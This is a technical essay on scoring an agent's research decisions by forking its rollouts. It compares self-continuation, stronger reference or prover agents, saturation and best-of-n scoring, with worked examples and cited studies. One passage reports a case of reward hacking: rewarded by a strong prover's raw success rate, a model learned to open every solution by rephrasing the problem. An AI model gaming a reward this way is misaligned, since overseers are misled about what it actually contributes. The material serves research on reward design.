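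The size of an execution gap depends on the chosen reference as well as the agent. A stronger reference might complete every kernel, and a weaker one might do no better than the agent.

### What a low score can mean

A low score under self-continuation can come from a poor idea or from poor execution. The table gives invented figures for three kernels, each of which a reference agent implements correctly 90% of the time.

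| Direction | Agent implements it correctly | Correct version pays off | Value to the agent | Value to the reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor idea: a kernel for an operation that takes little time | 20% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Good idea that the agent executes badly | 20% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| Good idea that the agent almost never manages to execute | 0.1% | 75% | 0.00075 | 0.675 |

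With 20 rollouts per branch, the badly executed idea would usually produce a few successes. All 20 rollouts would fail in about 4% of experiments on that idea, 82% on the poor idea, and over 98% on the idea that the agent almost never executes. An experimenter who sees 20 failures can rule out a value above about 0.14 with 95% confidence, but can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent couldn't execute it.

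Looking at the intermediate result helps. In the second case, about four of the 20 rollouts would contain a working kernel, and about three of those would beat the baseline, which suggests the idea is sound and the coding is weak. In the third case, there would usually be no working kernel to look at.

The comparison with the sweep remains useful to the agent even then. The agent can correctly choose the sweep from a contrast of about −0.57, although the contrast doesn't show how good the kernel idea is. If every rollout fails on both branches, the contrast is zero and gives no guidance. Yuan and colleagues discard such forks. Ties were also common in C3. Both halves of the rollouts separated at least some of the messages at 326 of 500 decision points in the two-agent team, but at only 163 of 500 in a four-turn workflow. Some of these ties will have been between messages that always succeeded.

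Mathematical reasoning offers evidence on how often a good step fails to lead to a correct answer. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model one of its failed solutions and a reference solution, and asked it to find its first mistake and write a single corrected step. The same model then carried on from several starting points.

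| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps before the mistake | 31 of 334 | 0.0726% |
| The same steps plus the original mistake | 29 of 334 | 0.0713% |
| The same steps plus the corrected step | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |

The corrected step raised the success rate about 22-fold, so the model's own continuations did reflect the better decision. The true factor may be smaller, because the reported figures don't match. Yang and colleagues describe 32 rollouts per problem, but solving 29 problems with that many rollouts would mean a success rate of at least 0.27%, which is higher than the rate they list. The listed rates would fit about 128 rollouts per problem.

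Even after the correction, the model never solved 254 of the 334 problems. Some of the corrected steps were probably wrong, because the model that wrote them makes mistakes and a larger model's corrections led to success on 101 problems. But many were probably right, and the model failed later in the solution. Self-continuation would give those steps the same score as a bad step. Yang and colleagues didn't have a stronger model finish the solutions, so they can't tell which corrected steps were right, and their results don't measure the execution gap.

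The first two rows also show that letting the model write a new step in place of the mistake worked no better than keeping the mistake. On problems this hard, comparing the agent's decision with alternatives sampled from the same agent would often show no difference, because those alternatives rarely include the better option.

### How training can stop the agent from practising

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues found that every attempt failed in more than 80% of the groups at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, training makes every step in the failed one less probable, including the correct steps. Scoring each decision separately solves part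 of this problem, but a correct decision still gets a low score if the agent usually fails afterwards.

This can start a feedback loop. The agent in the running example does badly with kernels, so training makes it choose them less often. It then gets less practice at writing them, and its kernels stay bad. With p as the share of runs in which it chooses the kernel and r as the share of kernels that it writes correctly, its expected score is

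J = 0.75pr + 0.57(1 − p).

The score changes with p at a rate of 0.75r − 0.57, so raising p lowers the score when r is below 0.76. The score changes with r at a rate of 0.75p, so the incentive to get better at kernels shrinks as the agent writes them less often.

As a simple model, suppose the agent initially chooses the kernel half the time, the value of the sweep stays fixed, and training follows the exact gradient on two parameters, the log-odds of p and the log-odds of r, with equal step sizes. Then p falls until r reaches 0.76 and rises afterwards. How far p falls depends heavily on the agent's initial skill.

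| Kernels written correctly at the start | Lowest share of runs in which the agent chooses the kernel |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 13 |
| 10% | 1 in 740 |
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |

An agent that starts at 20% gets through the dip and ends up preferring kernels. At 1 in 740, about half the training batches of 512 runs would contain no kernel. At 1 in 2 million, the agent would in practice never try one again. It would stay at the sweep's 0.57, although the reference agent shows that 0.675 is possible. The gradient is correct throughout, but it only describes the effect of small changes to the agent as it is.

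Forcing the kernel at a fork gives the agent some practice if training also uses the steps after the fork. C3 trains on those steps in its two-agent team, where the Actor writes four solutions for each of two plans and both roles learn from the results. PCCC-RL uses the continuations only to score the decision. Neither method helps if every continuation fails.

Yang and colleagues get around the lack of successes by first training the model to imitate the corrected steps. After this and further reinforcement learning, its accuracy on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad rose by nearly 14%. They still used self-continuation to select the training data, keeping a corrected step only if the model went on to solve the problem at least once in 32 attempts. This left 1,076 of 4,048 problems. In a test on 235 problems, the filter raised the success rate after imitation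 from 5.06% to 7.71%. The model apparently learned more from corrections from which it could already sometimes solve the problem.

That result fits a simple defence of the penalty, which is that avoiding work one would botch is sound judgment. A researcher who can't write graphics code and has a week left should tune the schedule, and a supervisor would be right to mark them down for attempting the graphics code instead. An agent that ignored its limits would waste its budget on projects that only a better agent could finish. On this view, 0.15 is an accurate score for a plan that is bad for this agent, and whether the penalty is a fault depends on what the score is for.

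The defence is weaker if the agent is going to improve, because the benefit of a decision can then come from what later versions do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, study this in coding agents that rewrite their own code. Such a system keeps a family tree of agents and repeatedly chooses one to produce a modified copy. Earlier systems favoured agents with high scores on coding benchmarks, assuming that good coders produce good successors. Wang and colleagues report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, and they instead value an agent by the combined results of its descendants.

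*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that uses the same selection rule. The system adds up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, then picks an agent at random, favouring those with a high combined success rate. Suppose one agent solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 20 of 80, while another solved 10 of 20 and its descendants 50 of 80. The second is more likely to be chosen because its combined record is 60 of 100 against 32 of 100, even though the first scored higher on its own.

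With this rule, Wang and colleagues' system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on two benchmarks while using less computing time. They tested the rule on changes to an agent's code, not on choices between research directions, but the same reasoning would apply to the kernel. An attempt that fails today could be worth making if it leads to an agent that writes kernels well. Rollouts from a frozen copy of the agent can't measure that benefit, because the copy learns nothing from one rollout to the next.

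Descendants' results still depend on which model does the later work. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improving AI, gives the example of STOP, a system in which a language model rewrites the program it uses to improve other programs. The rewritten program helped when GPT-4 ran it, but not when the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did.

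## Does a stronger agent give a truer score?

If weak execution hides the value of a good idea, one remedy is to hand both branches to a stronger agent. In the running example, that raises the kernel's score from 0.15 to 0.675 and the sweep's from 0.57 to 0.60. A flawless engineer would get 0.75 with the kernel and 0.60 with the sweep.

A shared reference also scores different agents on the same scale. Suppose two agents reach the same fork and both choose the kernel, but one writes 20% of kernels correctly and the other 90%. Self-continuation scores this decision at 0.15 for the first agent and 0.675 for the second, while a shared reference gives both 0.675. This works only if the agents also face the same forks. If the experimenter takes each agent's forks from its own runs, one agent may score higher because its earlier decisions left it better options.

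Whether the reference agent's score is truer depends on what it should match. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) define an action's value as the highest expected final score that any continuation policy could reach after it. They prove that optimizing a substitute score is safe if and only if, at every prefix, the substitute's top-ranked actions are also top-ranked by this standard. In the running example, the kernel is worth 0.75 and the sweep 0.60 by this standard, so the reference agent ranks them correctly and the agent itself does not. Wu and colleagues test their theory in a small tool-selection game where a computer can work out the best continuation exactly. Nobody can work that out for a research project, so a strong agent has to stand in for the best continuation policy.

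### What a prover adds

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, made the main argument for scoring a language model's steps by another model's continuations. They wanted to improve a model that solves mathematics problems step by step, which they call the base policy (π). A second model, the prover policy (μ), finishes solutions from the base policy's partial work. A step's credit is the prover's advantage: the chance that the prover succeeds after the step, minus the chance that it succeeds before it. The effective reward adds this credit to the base policy's own chance of success:

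Q(h, a; π) + αA(h, a; μ),

where α sets how much the prover counts.

The base policy isn't useful as its own prover. Its advantages lead to the same training update as rewarding final answers alone, because ordinary training already compares each step with the average. And if the base policy fails after nearly every step, its advantages are close to zero everywhere. A separate prover is useful because it can succeed after some steps where the base policy fails.

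Both options at a fork start from the same prefix, so the difference between their advantages under μ is the decision contrast under μ. Reference continuation therefore measures the second term of the effective reward and drops the first. In the running example, the kernel's effective reward minus the other option's is −0.42 + 0.075α, so the kernel scores higher only when α exceeds 5.6. Setlur and colleagues never score with the prover alone, so the agent's own limits still affect the score. They tested values of α on held-out problems and chose 0.2 to 0.5 for search and 3 to 5 for reinforcement learning.

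Their experiments used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Running the prover at every step would have taken a lot of compute, so they trained another model to predict its advantages. They used the effective reward in beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions. This was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and picking the one that a trained scorer ranked highest. In reinforcement learning, the effective reward raised accuracy by more than 6% over rewarding final answers alone, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Newer papers, such as *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), still use the method as a point of comparison.

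### When the prover is too strong

A very capable prover may solve the problem no matter what the base policy has just written. Its chance of success is then about the same before and after every step, so every advantage is near zero. This is saturation, where the continuer succeeds from nearly every branch and the branches get nearly equal scores.

It can happen in research too. Suppose a much faster reference agent takes over the running example and has time to try both ideas, whichever one the experimenter forces first. It implements both flawlessly and fails only if neither idea works. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.90 on both branches. The contrast is zero because the experimenter has changed only the order in which the agent tries the ideas.

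When both branch values are close to 1, a small difference between them takes many rollouts to detect. Telling a value of 0.96 from one of 0.94 takes about 1,900 rollouts of each branch, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of prover strength in an artificial task. A policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and scores 1 if they contain a hidden five-token sequence and 0 otherwise. The prover is a simple program with a strength γ. Whenever the latest tokens match the start of the hidden sequence, the program gives the next correct token a weight of γ and all the others an equal weight. If each of the others has a weight of 1, the prover continues correctly 26% of the time at strength 5, 52% at strength 15, and 88% at strength 100.

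The base policy was a small neural network trained on samples from a strength-5 policy. With a prover of strength 10, it reached perfect accuracy in 350 training rounds, about ten times as efficiently as with the final reward alone. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker ones rarely completed the sequence even when the base policy had part of it right. Stronger ones completed it almost equally often from every prefix, probably because ten tokens leave room to start again after a mistake. Noise can't explain this, since Setlur and colleagues used more than 100 rollouts for each value.

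A strong prover caused a different failure when Setlur and colleagues rewarded its raw chance of success, Q(h, a; μ), instead of its advantage. The base policy learned to begin every solution by rephrasing the problem. A strong prover usually succeeds after such a step, so the step earned a high reward although it contributed nothing. In the four examples they print, the model rephrases the question and then answers it, correctly in only one case. The advantage gives the rephrasing no credit because the prover was just as likely to succeed before it. A decision contrast also avoids the problem, because the subtraction removes whatever the prover could have achieved anyway. An experimenter who reports only the value of the chosen branch can still credit a step that contributed nothing.

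The results with real models are less tidy. In beam search with the three Gemma models as provers, these worked best:

| Base model | Most effective prover |
|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 9 billion |
| 9 billion | 27 billion |
| 27 billion | 9 billion |

Setlur and colleagues call the last row surprising because the largest model did better with a weaker prover than with itself as the prover. But the 27-billion-parameter prover in that row is also the base policy, so the result may only show that a model gains little from its own advantages. No prover in the test was stronger than the largest model. The first row is better evidence that a prover can be too strong, since the 2-billion model did better with the 9-billion prover than with the 27-billion one, although in the second row the strongest prover gave the best result.

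For reinforcement learning, they tried only the two smaller models as provers, and the smallest worked best for both base models. Trained predictors produced the scores in all these tests, so some of the differences between provers may come from how easy their advantages were to predict.

### Improving a policy and measuring a decision

Theorem 3.1 of Setlur and colleagues states which provers help. A good prover distinguishes the base policy's actions, meaning that its advantages vary a lot between them, and it is not too misaligned with the base policy, meaning that it doesn't rank the actions in the opposite order. For a small training update with α = 1, the theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in the base policy's expected score. Apart from constants and the size of the update, the bound is the average over prefixes of

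Var[A(h, a; μ)] + E[A(h, a; μ) × A(h, a; π)],

where a varies over the base policy's actions. The first term measures how well the prover distinguishes the actions, and the second measures how well the two policies agree.

The printed proof contains a sign error, however, and the first term doesn't follow from it. The correct expression is easy to find for a small update. The update raises an action's probability in proportion to its combined advantage, A(h, a; π) + A(h, a; μ). By the performance difference lemma, each such change improves the score in proportion to A(h, a; π). Multiplying the two gives

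E[A(h, a; π)²] + E[A(h, a; μ) × A(h, a; π)].

So the prover affects the immediate improvement only through the agreement term. It still has to distinguish between actions, because a prover whose advantages are all zero adds nothing to that term. A prover may also help over many updates by leading the base policy to try steps that help only later. The experiments are evidence that intermediate provers are useful, whether or not the theorem holds.

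In the running example, suppose the agent picks each option half the time. Its own advantages are −0.21 for the kernel and +0.21 for the sweep, while under the reference agent they are +0.0375 for the kernel and −0.0375 for the sweep. The expression comes to 0.0441 − 0.0079 = 0.0362, so the agent improves more slowly with this prover than without it. The theorem's bound would be −0.0065, which does not guarantee any improvement. The reference agent is therefore a poor training aid at this fork, although it ranks the two ideas in the same order as the best continuation does.

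The theorem is about improving a policy, and only part of it applies to measuring decisions. The reference must distinguish between the options in both cases, so saturation is a problem for both. Measurement doesn't require the reference to agree with the agent, because their disagreements show where the agent's poor execution may be hiding a good idea. The theorem also has no term for accuracy, and a reference could separate two options sharply just because it is bad at one of them.

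A theoretical result makes the choice of prover look less important for training. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal reward for individual steps, whereas raw values can lead to worse results. By the performance difference lemma, the prover μ's advantages over a run by the agent π add up, on average, to π's expected score minus μ's. Since μ's expected score is fixed, maximizing the expected sum also maximizes π's expected score. Prover strength may then affect how fast the agent learns, but not which behaviour is best.

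This guarantee needs the advantages of every step, including the execution. Choosing the kernel leads to a value of 0.675 under the reference agent. The value then rises to 0.75 if the agent writes a correct kernel and falls to zero if it writes a faulty one. The agent writes a correct kernel 20% of the time, so the coding step has an expected advantage of 0.20 × 0.075 − 0.80 × 0.675 = −0.525. Adding this to 0.675 gives 0.15, the value of choosing the kernel when the agent itself writes the code. Scoring with the reference agent therefore separates the credit for the decision from the penalty for faulty code. Training on the decision's credit alone omits this penalty, which is why it would lower the agent's score.

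### How well do continuations identify good steps?

The closest test of how accurate these scores are comes from mathematics. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared scores from continuations with human judgments of whether each step was correct. They had seven models finish solutions from the PRM800K test set and counted a step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The table gives F1 scores for five of these models. F1 falls when a method accepts wrong steps or rejects correct ones. For the last column, a language model judge first discounted continuations that succeeded by correcting the step being scored.

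| Continuer | F1 | F1 without corrected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maths model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Maths model, 7 billion | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| General model, 7 billion | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| General model, 14 billion | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| General model, 32 billion | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The smallest model in the table gave better labels than the largest, but size doesn't seem to be the cause, since the 32-billion-parameter general model did slightly better than the 7-billion one. The clearer difference is between the maths models and the general ones. Discounting the corrections shrinks the gap between the smallest and largest models from 0.149 to 0.051, so most of the gap comes from continuers that repaired a wrong step and then succeeded. Labelling a step correct if even one continuation succeeds makes such mislabelling more likely than averaging would.

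Weak continuers make the opposite mistake. *GenPRM* (2025) notes that on hard problems a continuer often fails even after a correct step, and varies the number of continuations with the estimated difficulty. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes both mistakes and warns that models trained to reflect on their work repair errors more often.

The same model can be too weak for one problem and too strong for another. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared four continuers with human annotations of 3,400 solutions. When a continuer placed the first error too early, it was usually on a problem that the continuer rarely solved. The more capable Qwen model placed the error too late mostly on problems that it usually solved, because it could often recover from the mistake.

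These studies measure whether a step is correct, and Xie and colleagues argue that correctness shouldn't depend on who continues. Setlur and colleagues reject correctness as the main goal, since a model may need a trivial or even wrong step to find the answer. Their view fits research decisions better. The choice between the kernel and the sweep is good or bad only because of what can follow, since neither is an error. The repairs that Xie and colleagues remove as noise may be part of an option's real value, if the people who carry on the project could make them too.

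### Older findings on strength and accuracy

The question of who should finish the work is older than language models. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) trained programs that make a series of connected choices to do things like work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. At each choice, their method tries every option, completes the rest and records the error in the result. For each completion, it picks at random between a fixed reference policy and the learner.

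They prove that completing with an imperfect reference can badly mislead the learner. In their example, the reference finishes with an error of 1 after the first option and slightly more than 1 after the second, so the first looks better. But the learner would finish far better after the second option, which can't be seen from the reference's completions. A reference that is stronger overall can cause the same problem wherever the agent has a better way to proceed.

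The experiments with sentence structure show how much the reference's quality matters. The figures are the percentage of words that the trained program attached to the right parent word.

| Who completes the work | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Mixture | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The last row doesn't use the reference, so the 0.7-point spread in its scores gives a rough idea of the noise. Completing with the optimal reference scored slightly higher than completing with the mixture, but the difference was within that noise. The optimal reference had access to the correct answers for the training sentences, which no research agent has, so the suboptimal column is more relevant. There, the mixture scored about 3 points higher than the reference. But in a simpler task, labelling each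 word's part of speech, completing with the reference gave 95.61% accuracy and the mixture 94.13%.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applies these ideas to language models, with a guide policy in place of the reference. The paper points out that pure imitation is limited by the guide's performance, and it combines imitation with reinforcement learning so that the model can surpass the guide.

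For measurement, a mixture is harder to interpret. If the reference agent finishes a share β of the rollouts and the agent being scored finishes the rest, the contrast is the weighted average 0.075β − 0.42(1 − β). At β = 0.5 it is about −0.17, and it favours the kernel only if the reference agent finishes more than 85% of the rollouts. Which option scores higher therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of β. Reporting the two contrasts separately is more informative.

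Research on computer Go gives the most direct evidence that a stronger policy can score positions less accurately. Many Go programs judge a position by averaging the results of quick simulated games played from it, much as a fork experiment averages rollouts. *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) compared a handcrafted simulation policy with policies learned from self-play. With little or no added randomness, the learned policies beat the handcrafted one by a margin of over 90%. But when each policy played 1,000 games from each of 200 labelled positions, the learned policies never came close to the handcrafted one's accuracy.

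The difference also showed in games against the program GnuGo. A search program using the best learned policy won 9.38% of them, barely more than the 8.88% it won with random simulations. With the handcrafted policy, it won 48.62%. Gelly and Silver suggest that each policy's bias leads to a particular set of simulated games. If those games end in ways that good play rarely would, their average result is misleading.

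Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, explain this by distinguishing strength from balance. A strong policy makes small errors, while a balanced policy makes errors that cancel on average. In their illustration, two players start from an even position and make 100 moves in total. In the strong pair, one player loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other loses 0.2. If the players alternate, the average result drifts about 5 points from the true value of zero. In the weak pair, both players lose an average of 0.5 points per move, so individual games vary more but the average result stays near zero.

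Silver and Tesauro then trained policies for balance and for strength on small boards. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Board | Trained for | Playing directly | Judging positions in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | Strength | 947 | 1159 |
| 5×5 | Balance | 719 | 1367 |
| 6×6 | Strength | 850 | 1023 |
| 6×6 | Balance | 658 | 1301 |

The balanced policies were about 200 points weaker as players but 200 to 280 points better when used in a search. Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010), in *CG2010 Simulation Balancing*, objected that this setting was very artificial because it used tiny boards and a stronger program to supply the correct evaluations. They then showed that balancing also worked on the 9×9 board, with a leading program that evaluated the positions itself.

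A contrast subtracts one branch from another, so the continuer's losses can cancel even though research has no opponent whose mistakes could offset them. A reference gives the ideal contrast of 0.15 between kernel and sweep if it falls short of the flawless engineer by the same amount on both branches. But a stronger reference can get even the sign wrong. A reference that completes half of all sweeps and half of all kernels has a contrast of 0.375 − 0.30 = +0.075. One that completes every sweep and 75% of kernels is better at both, yet its contrast is 0.5625 − 0.60 = −0.0375, which wrongly favors the sweep.

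Silver and Tesauro also note that a perfect policy would evaluate every position perfectly. This is consistent with the failure of strong provers, because a Go position is either won or lost under perfect play, whereas a perfect solver can answer a mathematics problem after almost any first step. The perfect solver's contrast of zero is correct, since no option has ruled out success, but it doesn't show which option would make the work easier for a less capable solver.

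### Directions that suit the reference

Every available reference has skills and habits of its own, and its scores will favour directions that suit them. Suppose a working kernel and a working change to the model's architecture would each pay off 70% of the time. With invented figures for two references that are equally capable overall:

| Reference | Kernels completed | Architecture changes completed | Kernel's lead |
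|---|---|---|---|
| Good at low-level code | 95% | 70% | +0.175 |
| Good at model design | 70% | 95% | −0.175 |

Both verdicts are wrong, because the ideas are equally good. Further rollouts would only make each wrong figure more precise. The bias could also affect comparisons between agents, because an agent built on the same model as the reference may tend to choose directions that this model carries out well, and would then look like the better judge. The handover may also be harder on one branch than the other.

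The simplest safeguard is to use several references and report each one's contrast. In the table, the experimenter would see from their disagreement that the result depends on skill. Averaging the contrasts would give the right answer here, but only because the two biases are opposite. Language models learn from similar data and may share weaknesses, so three references that are all poor at kernels could give the same wrong verdict.

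Ding and colleagues combine labels from three continuers and divide each score by the continuer's success rate on the whole problem, so that scores from strong and weak models are comparable. The mixed data gave better results, but it was also nearly twice as large as the original set. Dividing can't correct a single continuer's ranking of two branches, because both scores have the same divisor. It only keeps the strongest continuer from dominating an average.

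An experimenter can reduce saturation by using harder tasks or tighter budgets. If the very fast agent from the earlier example has time for only one idea, its scores fall from 0.90 on both branches to 0.75 for the kernel and 0.60 for the sweep. Detecting that difference of 0.15 takes about 150 rollouts per branch. Raising the margin by which a run must beat the baseline, or scoring the final loss instead of pass or fail, can have a similar effect. But each of these changes also alters what the score measures. A tight budget favours ideas that show results quickly, so it should resemble the budget of the project the decision is meant for.

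An experimenter can also choose a reference of intermediate strength, as the planted-sequence experiment suggests. The range of 8 to 15 has no direct equivalent for research agents, but a small pilot can show whether a candidate reference succeeds on nearly all branches or nearly none. The right strength will differ between tasks, and in Setlur and colleagues' experiments it also differed between base models. But a comparison of several agents needs a common scale, so it should use one reference, or one fixed set of them, that separates the options at most of the shared forks. The experimenter should choose it on pilot forks that don't count towards the result, because otherwise they could easily keep trying references until one gave the expected answer.

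## What does counting only the best of several continuations change?

Best-of-n continuation scores a branch by the best of its n rollouts. This is like a team writing four versions of a kernel and keeping the fastest, which wastes only the compute used on the other three. A weak agent then gets several chances at a difficult option, and the experimenter doesn't need a reference agent with its own habits.

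In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue that research should count only the best result. They define a discovery as a solution that scores above the best one known, and point out that a system can make one even if its average score is very low. Their system, TTT-Discover, stores its earlier solutions and repeatedly picks one to build on. It values each stored solution by the highest score reached from it so far, where earlier systems used the average. In a competition to write a fast kernel, its best entry ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The system also trains its model during the search, so this result doesn't show how much using the maximum contributed.

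### Pass-or-fail results

Suppose that each rollout succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and that the experimenter recognises every success. All n rollouts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the best-of-n value is

V_n = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Researchers usually call this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A higher q makes (1 − q)^n smaller and V_n larger, so the branch that ranks higher with one attempt ranks higher with any number of attempts. Only the gap between the branches changes. If q is 0, V_n is 0 for every n.

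With the agent carrying on in the running example, the values are:

| Attempts per branch | Sweep | Kernel | Kernel minus sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.006 |

The contrast grows at first and then almost disappears, because with enough attempts both branches score near the maximum. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the same narrowing between two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Standard reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate with one attempt from 19.2% to 42.6%. With 32 attempts, the two versions solved 62.7% and 69.4% of the problems.

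*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends reducing the rollouts to a single yes or no, counting a step as correct if any completion from it reaches the right answer. Once the data was filtered, models trained on these labels clearly outperformed models trained on averages. Such a label suits a question about correctness, since a correct step shouldn't lose credit for a later mistake. It suits the choice between kernel and sweep less well, because with eight rollouts per branch both options would get a yes in about 73% of experiments.

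When successes are rare, V_n is close to nq, so counting the best of n attempts multiplies both values and their contrast by about n. Detecting the contrast still takes no fewer rollouts. In an earlier example, two equally difficult kernels were worth 0.15 and 0.05 to the agent. With four attempts, their contrast rises from 0.10 to 0.29. By the sample-size formula, detecting that takes about 37 sets of four, or 148 rollouts of each branch, compared with roughly 140 for the original contrast.

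The experimenter doesn't have to run the rollouts in sets at all. With C successes in N rollouts, the usual estimate is the share of all possible selections of n rollouts that contain at least one success:

1 − (N − C choose n) / (N choose n).

For example, there are 4,845 ways to pick four rollouts out of 20. If three of the 20 succeeded, 2,380 of these selections contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 2,380/4,845, or about 0.51. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) confirms that this estimate is correct on average. It also warns that the estimate describes repeated attempts by the current agent and does not predict or limit what the agent could do after more training.

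### An early test of best-of-K provers

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues tested best-of-n continuation with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model acting as its own prover. The prover wrote n solutions from the base model's partial work and returned the one that a trained scorer ranked highest. In beam search, best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every beam size.

Their Remark 3.1 offers an explanation. If the base model's chance of success is around 1/K or lower, taking the best of K attempts multiplies its advantages by about K and their variance by about K², while any disagreement between the prover and the base model grows at most K-fold. When K is too large, the prover succeeds almost every time, whichever step it starts from.

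The K² scaling overstates the benefit for training, because it relies on the variance term that doesn't follow from the printed proof. With the corrected expression from the previous section, the benefit for rare successes grows roughly in proportion to K. With a perfect selector, a best-of-K prover ranks the steps at a prefix in the same order as the base model. This makes the prover safe, because the agreement term in the expression can't be negative. But because the rankings match, the prover also can't correct the base model when it ranks two branches wrongly.

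### Averages over many forks

The fixed order applies only to a single pair of branches. Yang (2026) explains in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that averages over many problems can change order as the number of attempts grows, because extra attempts help most where success is uncommon but possible. Suppose one agent succeeds 30% of the time at every fork, and another succeeds 80% of the time at half the forks and never at the rest. On average, the second agent leads 0.40 to 0.30 with one attempt per fork but trails 0.50 to 0.76 with four.

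The calculation so far treated the kernel's 75% chance of paying off as independent in each rollout. More plausibly, a correct kernel either helps this model or doesn't, so it would help in every rollout at 75% of such forks and in none at the rest. Repeated attempts then only give the agent more chances to write the code correctly. If the same is true of the sweep, the averages over many such forks are 0.75 × (1 − 0.80^n) for the kernel and 0.60 × (1 − 0.05^n) for the sweep.

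| Attempts per branch | Sweep | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The kernel's average overtakes the sweep's at eight attempts, and both approach what a flawless engineer would achieve. The same option still scores higher at each individual fork, but the size of its lead changes. The sweep's lead shrinks to almost nothing where both ideas work, while the kernel's lead grows towards 1 where only the kernel works. Under these assumptions, repeated attempts remove the penalty for weak execution from the average, as long as the agent can occasionally write a working kernel.

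In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

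Agents that use tools show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% all 20 times. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed almost all of them at least once and almost none all 20 times.

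Some of the dependence can come from the experiment itself. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs may share a prompt template or cache state. Li and colleagues therefore give every attempt its own copy of the database and tools.

Counting only the best of several attempts can also reverse the ranking by average when agents are trained. In one category of tool-use tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than its untrained version when each had one attempt. The trained agent matched the untrained one at about four attempts and led by 4 percentage points at 64.

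A stopping rule can create or hide such a reversal. Yang compared DeepScaleR with the model it was trained from on 1,000 mathematics problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 64. With a limit of 32,000, it fell behind at larger numbers of attempts. The original model wrote longer answers, and the 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of them, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's.

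### Graded results and the reward for spread

If the score is a number, such as the reduction in loss, counting only the best continuation can change the order of even a single pair of branches. Suppose branch A's results are normally distributed with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, and branch B's with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.20.

| Attempts per branch | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
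|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.669 |

On average, the better of two normally distributed results lies 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three lies 0.846 above it. B's mean is 0.10 lower and its standard deviation is 0.15 higher, so B has the higher expected best result once this multiple exceeds 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67, which first happens with three continuations.

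Spread still affects the ranking when scores are converted to passes and fails, and the pass mark determines how much. With a pass mark of 0.55, A passes 84% of the time and B 40%. With a pass mark of 0.65, A passes 16% of the time and B 23%, so B ranks higher from the first attempt.

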